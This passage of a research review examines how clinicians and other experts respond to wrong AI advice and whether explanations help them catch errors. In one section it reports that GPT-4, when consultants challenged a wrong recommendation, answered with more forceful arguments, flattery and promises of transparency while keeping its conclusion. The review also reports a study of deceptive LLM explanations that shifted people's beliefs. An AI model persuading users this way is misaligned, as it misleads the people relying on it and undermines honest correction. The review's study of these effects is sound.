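Wrong advice affected the most experienced people less in every row. In the two mammogram experiments it still harmed them 61% and 72% as much as it harmed the least experienced, but in the other two it harmed them hardly at all. Each group was so small that one unusually careful person could change its result, although it would be surprising for all four differences to go the same way by chance. Experience therefore seems to reduce over-reliance, and the fourth view, taken literally, is probably wrong.

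Being good at a task without AI may protect people less than experience does. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, part of a published exchange about AI and medical decisions, reports that the best-performing clinicians made 26 wrong diagnoses without AI and 38 with it. But if the researchers chose these clinicians for their unaided scores, some had probably been lucky and would have done worse the next time anyway.

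### Cancers that the AI missed

Experienced readers are also much more vulnerable to some errors than to others. The aneurysm experiment tested only false alarms, but *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also tested missed cancers. Its 10 readers worked in the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years of experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas.

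On the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But their accuracy on normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three AI marks, which had suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on it without AI, but only two did so with the marks. The low scores may have reassured them, in this case correctly.

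When the AI marks something harmless, an expert can examine it and may recognise it as a loop in a blood vessel. When the AI misses a cancer, she has no mark to judge and has to find the tumour in an image that the AI seems to have cleared. Twelve screening radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* spent more time on suspicious areas when they had AI support and looked at less of the rest of the breast. When Taib and colleagues' readers viewed cancers that the AI had missed, they also fixed their eyes on fewer points per second with AI than without it (0.44 compared with 0.47). The fall is only about 6%, so a less thorough search is unlikely to explain the whole loss. Some readers may have seen the tumour and decided that it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

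The 32-point fall applies only to cancers that the AI misses, and the researchers included far more of these than a reader would normally see in screening. Every reader also did the AI round second. But the experiment is still strong evidence for the milder version of the view, because the readers were experts in the exact task and the researchers had measured how well they did it without AI.

### Why professionals follow wrong advice

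Many professionals abandon a correct answer they have already reached when an AI gives a wrong one. Pesapane and colleagues' radiologists gave up a correct first reading for the AI's altered category in 61 of 180 cases. When the AI's answer came first, they went along with the altered category in 65 of 180 cases. Showing the advice first made no detectable difference to accuracy in Xu and colleagues' skin experiments. Anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little, may still play some part in these errors. If it were the main cause, though, professionals who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's would be much safer.

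Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes. The physicians in the drug experiments gave the drug mainly to patients the AI predicted would benefit, and so saw mostly the recoveries they expected. Explanations can encourage the same habit. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) review two studies by Naiseh and colleagues of physicians and pharmacists who prescribed cancer treatment. Some of these clinicians consulted the explanations just to confirm their first judgment. The clinicians also accepted more recommendations when explanations came with them, but the explanations didn't help them identify the wrong ones. Direct evidence from breast imaging is still limited, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* acknowledges.

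Time pressure is a plausible cause, but none of these experiments varied how long people had. Radiologists at every level in the aneurysm experiment were 19–28% faster with AI, and some said it encouraged complacency. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists also became faster as the experiment went on. Faster reading can be a benefit of AI or a result of practice, so it isn't evidence of carelessness by itself.

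Some professionals follow advice they don't believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up on the AI's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. A better explanation would not change their decision, because they already suspect the AI is wrong.

Heatmaps also leave out much of what an expert needs. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that a heatmap "indicates where, not why". The heatmap doesn't show a radiologist whether the AI was right to call a patch of tissue cancer, and it may make a wrong answer more convincing by drawing her attention to something that does look odd.

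His own experiment is the best evidence against this argument. When heatmaps accompanied the altered categories, the radiologists followed 17.8% of them instead of 36.1%, and the least experienced group improved the most, from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced radiologists still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases. The heatmap round always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers had also altered the category after the AI produced it, so if the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original reading, a radiologist could have noticed that the heatmap and the category didn't match. With Jabbour and colleagues' biased model, the prediction and the explanation reflected the same bias, so a clinician could only catch the error by recognising that the highlighted feature was irrelevant.

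## The view that questioning the tool matters more than being given an explanation

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the explanations showed the biased model's fault, but the accuracy of clinicians who saw them still fell by 9 points. An explanation helps only people who use it. Supporters of the fifth view think the most important thing is to investigate AI results that differ from one's own judgment, and that a professional can often do this even when the tool gives no reasons.

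The main evidence for this view is *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), a field study of three radiology departments whose AI tools all lacked explanations. Only one department regularly investigated its tool's results, and seniority did not explain the difference.

### Three departments in one hospital

The researchers began their fieldwork in January 2019 at a large American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. Over ten months they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The radiologists were often teaching students and residents, so they tended to explain their reasoning aloud.

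Each department used AI for one task. Chest radiologists used it to find lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. Breast radiologists used it to find cancers on mammograms, and children's radiologists used it to estimate bone age, a measure of whether a child's skeleton is developing normally. All three tools used neural networks and had done well in published tests. The radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the AI's result, and the two differed in most of the cases the researchers observed.

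| | Chest | Breast | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CT scan with many thin cross-sections | Four flat and four three-dimensional images | One X-ray of the hand |
| AI's result | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes on spots classified as malignant | An age in years and months |
| Main difficulty for the radiologist | Finding every nodule | Deciding whether a spot is cancer | Little difficulty |
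| Usual response to a different result | Investigated it and often revised the diagnosis | Glanced at it and dismissed it | Looked at the same images again and kept the first answer |

Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' methods "AI interrogation practices", meaning anything experts do to relate the AI's conclusion to their own. They describe the chest department's use of AI as engaged because the radiologists tried to understand each result and were willing to change their minds. Use is unengaged when professionals ignore the results or accept them without much reflection. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that unengaged use is close to automation, even though a person still signs the report. That description fits a doctor who accepts every result, but the breast and bone-age radiologists mostly ignored theirs, so they were in effect working mostly without the tool.

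### A chest scan with three extra marks

One chest radiologist, Dr. T, finished reading a CT scan and then opened the AI's results, which included three marks on spots he had not reported as nodules. The software gave no reason for the marks, so he went back to the scan and examined each spot. He rejected one mark and added the other two nodules to his diagnosis.

To examine a marked spot, chest radiologists zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring cross-sections, because a blood vessel continues from one to the next, while a nodule stops abruptly. They changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density. They also looked at earlier scans, since a nodule that has stayed the same size for years is probably harmless. Some checks took only moments, as when one radiologist, Dr. F, recognised two unexpected marks as pieces of normal bone.

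These checks gave Dr. T enough additional information about the patient's lung to decide whether each mark was right, though none of them showed how the software works.

This method's weakness is that it starts with a disagreement. When neither the radiologist nor the AI had found any nodules, the radiologist felt more certain and quickly finished the report, so an error that both had made would go uncorrected. The method also does little to catch cancers that the AI leaves unmarked, which experienced screeners in Taib and colleagues' study often missed. The chest radiologists had at least searched the scan themselves before they saw the AI's result.

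### Why only the chest radiologists investigated

Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, and all three departments were positive about new technology. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three other conditions made the difference.

The first difference was in the images. A CT scan gives a radiologist a lot to inspect from new angles, whereas a radiologist judging bone age has one X-ray and a textbook of standard images to compare it with. Dr. D judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9 years, and the AI's result was closer to 10. She looked at the same X-ray and textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer. The tool's precision made checking even harder, because radiologists estimate bone age in steps of a year and had no way to assess a result such as 11 years and 8 months.

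The breast radiologists were also short of time. Each evaluated more than 100 patients a day, at an average of less than three minutes each. Doctors usually ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are in doubt, but the AI gave one for every patient, including the easy cases. Whenever its opinion differed from the radiologist's, she had more work to do.

The remaining condition was that radiologists believed the tool could detect what they missed. Chest radiologists worried constantly about overlooking a nodule, and the AI had found some that they had missed. When the AI results failed to load for one of them, Dr. V, she set the case aside and called a technician, then reluctantly wrote her report without them. Breast radiologists had spent years looking at marks on harmless calcium deposits and scars. They also found it harder to decide whether a spot was cancer than to find it,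 and a mark without a reason did little to help them decide.

The three departments differed in all these respects at once, so the fieldwork can't show which condition mattered most. Chest radiologists were also under heavy time pressure and still made time to investigate, which suggests that their belief in the tool mattered a good deal. That belief may simply have been accurate. If most of the marks on mammograms were useless, the breast radiologists were right to give them little weight, and the lesson would be that people investigate tools that have proved worth investigating.

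The finding about seniority is also limited, because all 40 participants were licensed doctors or senior fellows about to take up posts. The study compared experts with slightly less experienced experts, so it doesn't show that novices could question an AI in the same way. Nearly every check the chest radiologists made depended on knowing what a nodule looks like, so expertise may be necessary but not sufficient for questioning the tool.

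### Whether questioning improved the diagnoses

Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure whether the final diagnoses were right, because they had no long-term information about the patients' health. The study therefore shows that the chest radiologists took the AI's results into account, but not that their patients benefited. Dr. T may have added two real nodules to his diagnosis or two false alarms. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that experts who regularly revise their judgments to match an AI may reproduce its mistakes.

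In one breast case, a radiologist asked a patient to return for more imaging because of a spot on her mammogram that the AI had not marked. A week later, Dr. L judged from the new images that the spot was harmless. If the first radiologist had given some weight to the absence of a mark, the patient might have avoided the extra test. But breast radiologists thought it would be wrong to drop a concern because the AI hadn't marked it, and the AI may also leave a real cancer unmarked.

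The study took place at a single well-funded hospital with world-leading specialists, and Lebovitz and colleagues suspect that unengaged use is more likely where resources are scarcer. The hospital's tools in 2019 could only mark a spot or give an age, so they had little in common with the language models many doctors now use.

The biggest gap is that none of the three tools explained its results, so the fieldwork shows that radiologists can question an AI without explanations, but not that questioning matters more than having them. Lebovitz and colleagues claim more modestly that explanations may make engaged use possible but don't guarantee it, because doctors also need the time and motivation to study them. They say explicitly that questioning is no substitute for explanations, and they want developers to keep working on tools that provide them.

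### Negotiating over sepsis treatment

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) did vary the explanations that intensive care clinicians received with AI advice on treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), or both, and they often disagree about the doses. The AI had learned from the records of about 18,000 patients. It assigned each new patient to one of 750 groups and recommended the combination of doses with the best estimated outcome for that group.

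The 24 clinicians each made decisions about four real patients from a database while thinking aloud. They had no AI help with the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced the patient's grouping. For the fourth, they saw five alternative treatments, with the AI's score for each and how often other clinicians had chosen it. Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately picked cases where the AI's recommendation differed from common practice.

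Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than without it (p = 0.018), and said it increased their confidence more. But their choices hardly changed. They matched the AI's recommendation on both treatments in about 42% of cases with each of the three displays, compared with 33% when they had not seen any recommendation. That is a difference of about two of the 24 decisions per display.

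Although the totals were similar, the recordings showed that clinicians used the advice in four ways. Seven ignored it in every case. Two accepted at least part of it every time, and three either followed it completely or decided alone, depending on how sure they were. The largest group, twelve clinicians, adopted one part of a recommendation and changed, rejected or postponed the rest, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. One clinician, for example, thought a small dose of vasopressor was reasonable but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. Another agreed that the patient needed fluid and was happy to leave the exact dose to the AI.

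All these clinicians used the same tool on the same patients, so the conditions that differed between Urbanside's departments can't explain why the clinicians responded differently. Experience doesn't seem to explain it either, since those who ignored the advice included a trainee with less than a year in intensive care and a senior physician with more than ten years.

Explanations did matter to the clinicians who negotiated. One had planned to start vasopressors but switched to fluids after seeing the chart of alternatives. Another rejected a recommendation because the chart listed a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product, as a reason to give fluids, and the clinician couldn't see why that would follow. The negotiators rated the advice 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 2.8 from everyone else. So in this study questioning the tool and having an explanation complemented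 each other, and explanations were most useful to people already willing to argue with the advice.

No one knows whether negotiating led to better treatment, because no one can say what the best decision was for these patients. A clinician who combines part of the AI's plan with part of her own may gain the strengths of both, or may give a treatment that no one has evaluated. The displays also always appeared in the same order, so growing familiarity with the software could explain part of the higher ratings.

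### Going back to the patient

Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to collect more information at the bedside. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, "what I would do is walk into the room", raise the patient's legs and use ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. These checks produce evidence the AI never had, and they can settle the disagreement whether or not the AI gives an explanation. The clinicians in the study had only the recorded data, which may be one reason many of them stuck to their first plan.

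Interviews with 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia also support this view. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, the researchers showed them a prototype that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Two methods of explaining the same alert each listed the three factors that had contributed most to it. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but the second method's list left it out. For another patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

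The conflict did not much trouble the participants, who cared more about whether the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and consider it alongside everything else they knew. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because finding out what was wrong was the staff's job.

The researchers showed clinicians only correct alerts, so the interviews provide no evidence of how they would respond to a persuasive explanation of a false one. Participants also described what they would do, which may differ from what they do on a busy ward. The researchers conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as people learn how well it performs. That is plausible, but none of the 14 participants had used this kind of AI-based tool at work, so the conclusion is a prediction about experience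 they didn't yet have.

### When there is no time to question the tool

Doctors can question an AI's advice only if they look at it. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a four-week trial of 1,138 patients, published in *Nature Medicine*. An emergency department gave one of two parallel units an assistant called SHAKED, built on several large language models. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients.

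Use of the assistant still fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each extra hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at one point in a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Yesil blames tiredness, but the hours on shift could also reflect a growing queue of patients, or doctors handling later cases in ways that left less use for the assistant. Whatever the cause, the result supports Lebovitz and colleagues' point about time. People stop using even an accurate tool if consulting it feels like extra work, and investigating a result takes longer than opening it. The odds that doctors would use the assistant were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98), which suggests that they used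 it where they expected it to be worth the effort.

Selective use can be sensible, but it is risky if the end of a shift is when doctors are worst at judging whether they need help. The trial can't settle this, because knowing whether a doctor opened or closed the assistant doesn't tell us whether she questioned its advice or decided well.

Field evidence of this kind is still rare. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 20 studies, found only eight that tested a tool live or prospectively in an emergency department, and most studies involved a single centre.

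### Disagreements that a doctor can't settle alone

The best argument against putting questioning ahead of explanations is that without an explanation, a doctor sometimes has nothing to question. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while a highly accurate AI recommends another without giving a reason. If she keeps her own plan, she probably chooses the worse treatment. If she defers, she abandons her judgment without knowing what was wrong with it, and she can't properly explain the decision to the patient.

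Suppose the AI shows that its recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into this and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a certain disease, which she had overlooked. She changes her plan and knows why. In another case, she might see that the AI had given ethnicity too much weight and overrule it. Lim and colleagues call this critical engagement. It is close to what Lebovitz and colleagues mean by engaged use, except that here the doctor examines the AI's reasons.

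Dr. T escaped the dilemma because the scan could settle his disagreement with the AI, and an intensive care doctor may escape it with an ultrasound. The bone-age radiologists could not escape it. They guessed that the software might be relying on the wrist bones, which some of them considered less reliable than the fingers. A map of the areas that influenced the result would have tested that guess, but the hospital had not installed the existing technology for producing one. For this task, an explanation might have been the only way to start questioning the tool.

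Lim and colleagues limit their argument to explanations that closely reflect how the AI reached its answer, and they accept that such explanations may be impossible for the most capable models. They don't claim that explanations are essential or should outweigh accuracy. They are wary of a separate language model that produces plausible reasons for whatever the first AI recommends, and compare it to a skilled speaker who can make a convincing case for almost anything.

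### Questioning a chatbot

A language model can also generate arguments for its own answers. Lifshitz, one of the researchers at Urbanside, later worked on a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used OpenAI's GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of them requests to clarify or justify a suggestion.

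GPT-4 usually responded to such challenges with more forceful arguments for its original recommendation, even when that recommendation was wrong. It first added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the same conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

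The consultants' questioning resembled the chest radiologists', but their evidence came from the system they were questioning. The software at Urbanside could only mark a spot, so the radiologists had to consult the scan. A consultant who asks a chatbot to justify a figure gets more text from the same source, and may become more confident without having checked anything. Walsh describes the model's tactics but not how often they worked, and later models may respond differently to a challenge. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, which for these consultants would have meant consulting the company's own figures.

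## Whether explanations give experts anything to check

The consultants who challenged GPT-4 could not test its arguments inside the chat, and most clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment failed to use heatmaps that exposed the biased model. A skeptic of explanations could take both results as evidence that experts gain little from explanations of any kind, which would be a reason to leave them out of tools for professionals. Fok and Weld would conclude only that experts gain little from explanations they can't test, which would be a reason to build better ones.

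### Plain answers, lists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. For each of 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, the radiologists read a short description, looked at one or two CT or MRI images, and typed a diagnosis.

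The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without support or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, and did not correct the model's mistakes. The plain answer gave one diagnosis with little or no justification. The list gave the five most likely diagnoses with a short comment on each. The step-by-step reasoning gave one diagnosis and the findings that pointed to it, in about 190 words.

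One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful right eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and growths in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had a melanoma of the eye, but GPT-4's list of diagnoses began with metastatic carcinoma and did not include melanoma. Its step-by-step answer gave the right diagnosis, partly because years of blindness suggested a long-standing disease in that eye. A radiologist can check that argument against the patient's history.

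| Advice | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no support | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first item), 80% (anywhere on the list) | +2.5 points | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Most of the figures for following advice are ranges because the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct, which the researchers judged separately from whether the diagnosis was correct. For the list, they counted only the first item as the advice.

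Step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain over no support (p = 0.001, confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). It also outperformed the plain answer by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the list by 9.7 points (p = 0.004). In Xu and colleagues' skin experiments, however, physicians gained least from written reasoning.

### Whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but this is true only in comparison with the list, not with the plain answer. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses in 30.4% of cases, and those who saw a plain answer did so in 25.0% to 30.6%. If the reasoning had exposed the errors, its readers should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses.

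The gain came from the cases GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain answer, and the radiologists followed its right diagnoses more readily when they saw the reasoning. By a rough calculation from these rates, a typical radiologist followed 14.5 to 15 right diagnoses with the reasoning and 12.2 to 13.5 without it. That difference is 5 to 14 points of accuracy, which could account for the whole 7.2-point advantage even if the radiologists caught no more errors.

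Some of that advantage comes from GPT-4 itself, because asking a model to reason step by step can change its answer as well as its explanation. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists' odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the plain answer (p = 0.016). But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which correctness did not differ between formats. There, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the plain answer and 77.6% without support.

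This second check is weak, because the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 8 cases. The radiologists with advice got nearly all of them right, so GPT-4 probably did too, leaving few errors to catch. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by having a separate classifier make every diagnosis, so that GPT-4V could change only the explanation. That difference may be one reason the two experiments had different results for written reasoning.

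The radiologists' response to faulty reasoning also suggests that they did not check it closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it in 94.0% of cases if the reasoning contained errors and in 90.8% if it did not. They may have reached the diagnosis themselves and seen no need to study the reasoning. Or they may have tried to reconcile the errors with the diagnosis. *AI Knows Best?* describes earlier research in which most people who saw a flawed explanation of a right decision did this and did not doubt the decision.

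The list did the most harm. GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong in 7 cases, and in 3 of those the right diagnosis was second on the list, yet radiologists usually gave the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. This may explain the cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but not those where it was second. The list gave radiologists alternatives but little help in choosing between them.

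The experiment has limits that affect all these comparisons. The radiologists never recorded a first diagnosis, so some who "followed" a wrong answer may have reached it on their own. Only 23 radiologists saw the reasoning, and it led to a wrong diagnosis in only four cases. The version of GPT-4 dates from early 2024, although even that model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

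The benefit of reasoning varied little with expertise. General radiologists did significantly better with reasoning than with the list, and so did subspecialists on cases in their own field. Everyone in the experiment was a radiologist, so the results don't show whether novices would have done as well with the same text.

### Heatmaps on circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations helped experts catch errors in only one of two experiments. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which had one. Everyone saw a score from 0 to 100 from an AI, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of each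 group to see a heatmap as well. The scores were the same with and without the heatmap, so the explanation could not change the advice, unlike in the GPT-4 experiment.

| | Boards, score only | Boards, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
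| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 points (p = 0.001) and the radiologists' by 4.7 (p = 0.01). The workers overruled more wrong predictions (p = 0.007) and followed more right ones, as people do when they use an explanation to check an answer. The radiologists followed more right predictions but also more wrong ones. Their accuracy improved because the AI was usually right, as happened with the novice in the first section, whose score rose while she caught fewer errors.

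The published accuracy figures imply that the AI made about five mistakes in each experiment, of which two were missed faults or lesions and three were false alarms. Radiologists caught 57.7% of the AI's errors without heatmaps and 50.8% with them, a difference of about a third of one X-ray per person. That is too little to show that heatmaps made them worse at catching errors, and there is no sign that heatmaps made them better at it. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without a heatmap, so their whole gain came from raising fewer false alarms.

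The workers and the radiologists had very different things to check. Each worker had a picture of a faultless board, and the heatmap marked places where the product seemed to differ from it. The worker could check a mark by comparing that spot in the pictures of the product and the faultless board to see whether a component was missing. An X-ray heatmap marked the regions that mattered most to the AI's prediction. The radiologist still had to decide whether a shadow in that region was a lesion, just as she would have without the heatmap.

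Workers and radiologists differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the reference picture explains their different results. Senoner and colleagues also repeated the factory task with non-experts recruited online, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points (p < 0.001). The experts' gain was 1.4 points larger, with a standard error of about 2.8, so chance could easily explain the gap. This makes the reference-picture explanation more plausible, because we would expect both groups to benefit if anyone can compare two pictures of a circuit board.

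### Pictures of the wrong bird

Explanations can also contradict the advice they accompany. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 136 people who identified birds from photographs. A short test divided them into 83 experts, who scored 84% on average, and 53 non-experts, who scored 39%.

Each participant identified 12 birds. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer with an explanation and could change their own. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six. Some participants saw a sentence describing the bird's features, and others saw the three most similar pictures from the training data. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if the AI was wrong. Half the explanations were correct in this sense, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

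Experts could use mismatched similar pictures to resist wrong advice, but matching pictures often led them to give up a right answer. Experts who had started with the right answer and then received wrong advice kept their answer 57% of the time when the pictures did not match the AI's species, but only 29% of the time when they did (p < 0.01). In one mismatch, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three pictures showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers did not name the species in the pictures, so only someone who knew warblers could have noticed.

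Whether the written description matched the species the AI named made no significant difference to how often experts kept right answers (9 points, p = 0.41). Adding "definitely" or "might be" to an explanation did not change how much people relied on the AI either.

Non-experts resisted wrong advice less often than experts, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether explanations affected their resistance, because their own first answers were seldom right. Before seeing any advice, they named only 6% to 8% of the birds correctly, which leaves about a dozen right first answers for each type of explanation across all their cases with wrong advice. They did respond to the pictures when the AI was right, switching to its answer 26 percentage points more often when the pictures matched (p = 0.01). With matching pictures, their final accuracy was 49.3%, almost exactly what they would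 have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. With mismatched pictures it fell to 36.7%, so doubting the AI did not help these participants, who could rarely name the bird themselves.

Experts' doubts may also have led them to reject correct answers. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer 16 points less often if the pictures did not match, although this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The design made such errors likely, because mismatches were as common with right answers as with wrong ones.

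An explanation is useful as a warning only if it goes wrong more often when the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the pictures fail to match in 8 of those 80 and in 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The AI is then wrong in 10 of the 18 cases with a mismatch (56%) but in only 10 of the other 82 (12%), so a person who notices a mismatch has good reason to look again. If half the pictures failed to match whether the AI was right or wrong, the AI would be wrong in 10 of the 50 cases with a mismatch. That is 20%, the same as its overall error rate, so a mismatch alone would be no reason for extra doubt.

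Morrison and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation. Their experiment therefore shows that the kind of explanation matters, but not that experts do better with an explanation than without one. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Imperfections of XAI*, but they appear to have used the same 136 participants, so their article is not independent confirmation.

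### Wrong reasons for right answers

*Don't Be Fooled*, a later study by Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), looked more closely at correct advice with a wrong explanation. The researchers recruited 160 people online, without regard to background, to sort buildings into three architectural styles. The AI's answers were always right. A quarter of the participants had no AI. The rest saw its answer alone, with a correct explanation, or with an explanation that described features visible in the picture but gave the wrong reasons for the style.

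| | No AI | Answer alone | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the AI available | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy afterwards, without it | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |

The AI was always right, so people's accuracy when using it shows how often they followed its advice. People shown wrong explanations usually accepted the right answer anyway. They rejected it in 14.0% of cases, compared with 7.5% for people shown correct explanations (p = 0.021), and were about as accurate as people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

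Some participants seem to have learned the wrong reasons from the explanations. When participants later described each style in their own words, those who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6% for correctness, against 62.4% for those who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). They did not do significantly worse at classifying new buildings without help, although they scored about 9 points below the group that had seen correct explanations (p = 0.085). A novice can therefore get every answer right with an AI's help and still come away with a worse understanding of the subject, which they would need to check the AI's explanations later.

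The study included no experts, so it can't show whether they would have spotted the faulty reasons. Its explanations were also plainly right or plainly wrong, as in the bird experiment. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that such experiments rarely test intermediate degrees of correctness, and that they use images, where people's own intuition can make up for a poor explanation. One subtle error among several true statements may be much harder to catch.

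### Convincing explanations of errors

Doctors can rate faulty AI explanations as highly as sound ones. In *Painting the Black Box White* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists diagnosed 20 heart tracings with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and made 8 of the 20 incorrect or not fully relevant. For how understandable, appropriate and useful they were, readers rated these 8 about as highly as the other 12 (p = 0.791). Less experienced readers gave higher ratings than specialists (p = 0.012).

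Readers changed their diagnoses more often after explanations they rated highly (correlation 0.57, p = 0.007). Most of that link came from changes toward the right diagnosis. The correlation between ratings and changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one was weaker, at 0.39, and not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The tracings therefore show that high ratings are not evidence of a sound explanation, but they give only weak evidence that highly rated explanations lead doctors to make errors.

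Knee scans provide stronger evidence of harm. Cabitza and Campagner (2023), in *Rams, hounds and white boxes*, analysed the same 44 heart readers together with 12 radiologists who looked for injuries on 240 knee scans. When the radiologists recorded their own diagnosis first, they switched to a wrong AI diagnosis significantly more often if it came with a heatmap. With a heatmap added to the AI's answer, accuracy fell from 85% to 80% among the eight subspecialists and from 84% to 73% among the other four radiologists, but neither fall was significant because there were so few people. When the AI's answer came first, heatmaps made almost no difference.

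Cabitza and Campagner call this the "white-box paradox", because explanations meant to make an AI transparent can have no effect or do harm. The knee result also counts against the idea that forming an opinion first protects experts from persuasive explanations, although 12 radiologists are too few to settle that.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes how people can notice a language model's wrong answer when its explanation is poor, but may accept the answer when the explanation is credible. Better-written explanations could therefore make errors harder to notice. People in the study who trusted the AI more did worse.

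A reader who knows nothing about a subject can still notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given for it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations of news headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines and doubt true ones than a wrong label alone did. But people found explanations less credible when the logic was invalid.

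### What makes an explanation testable

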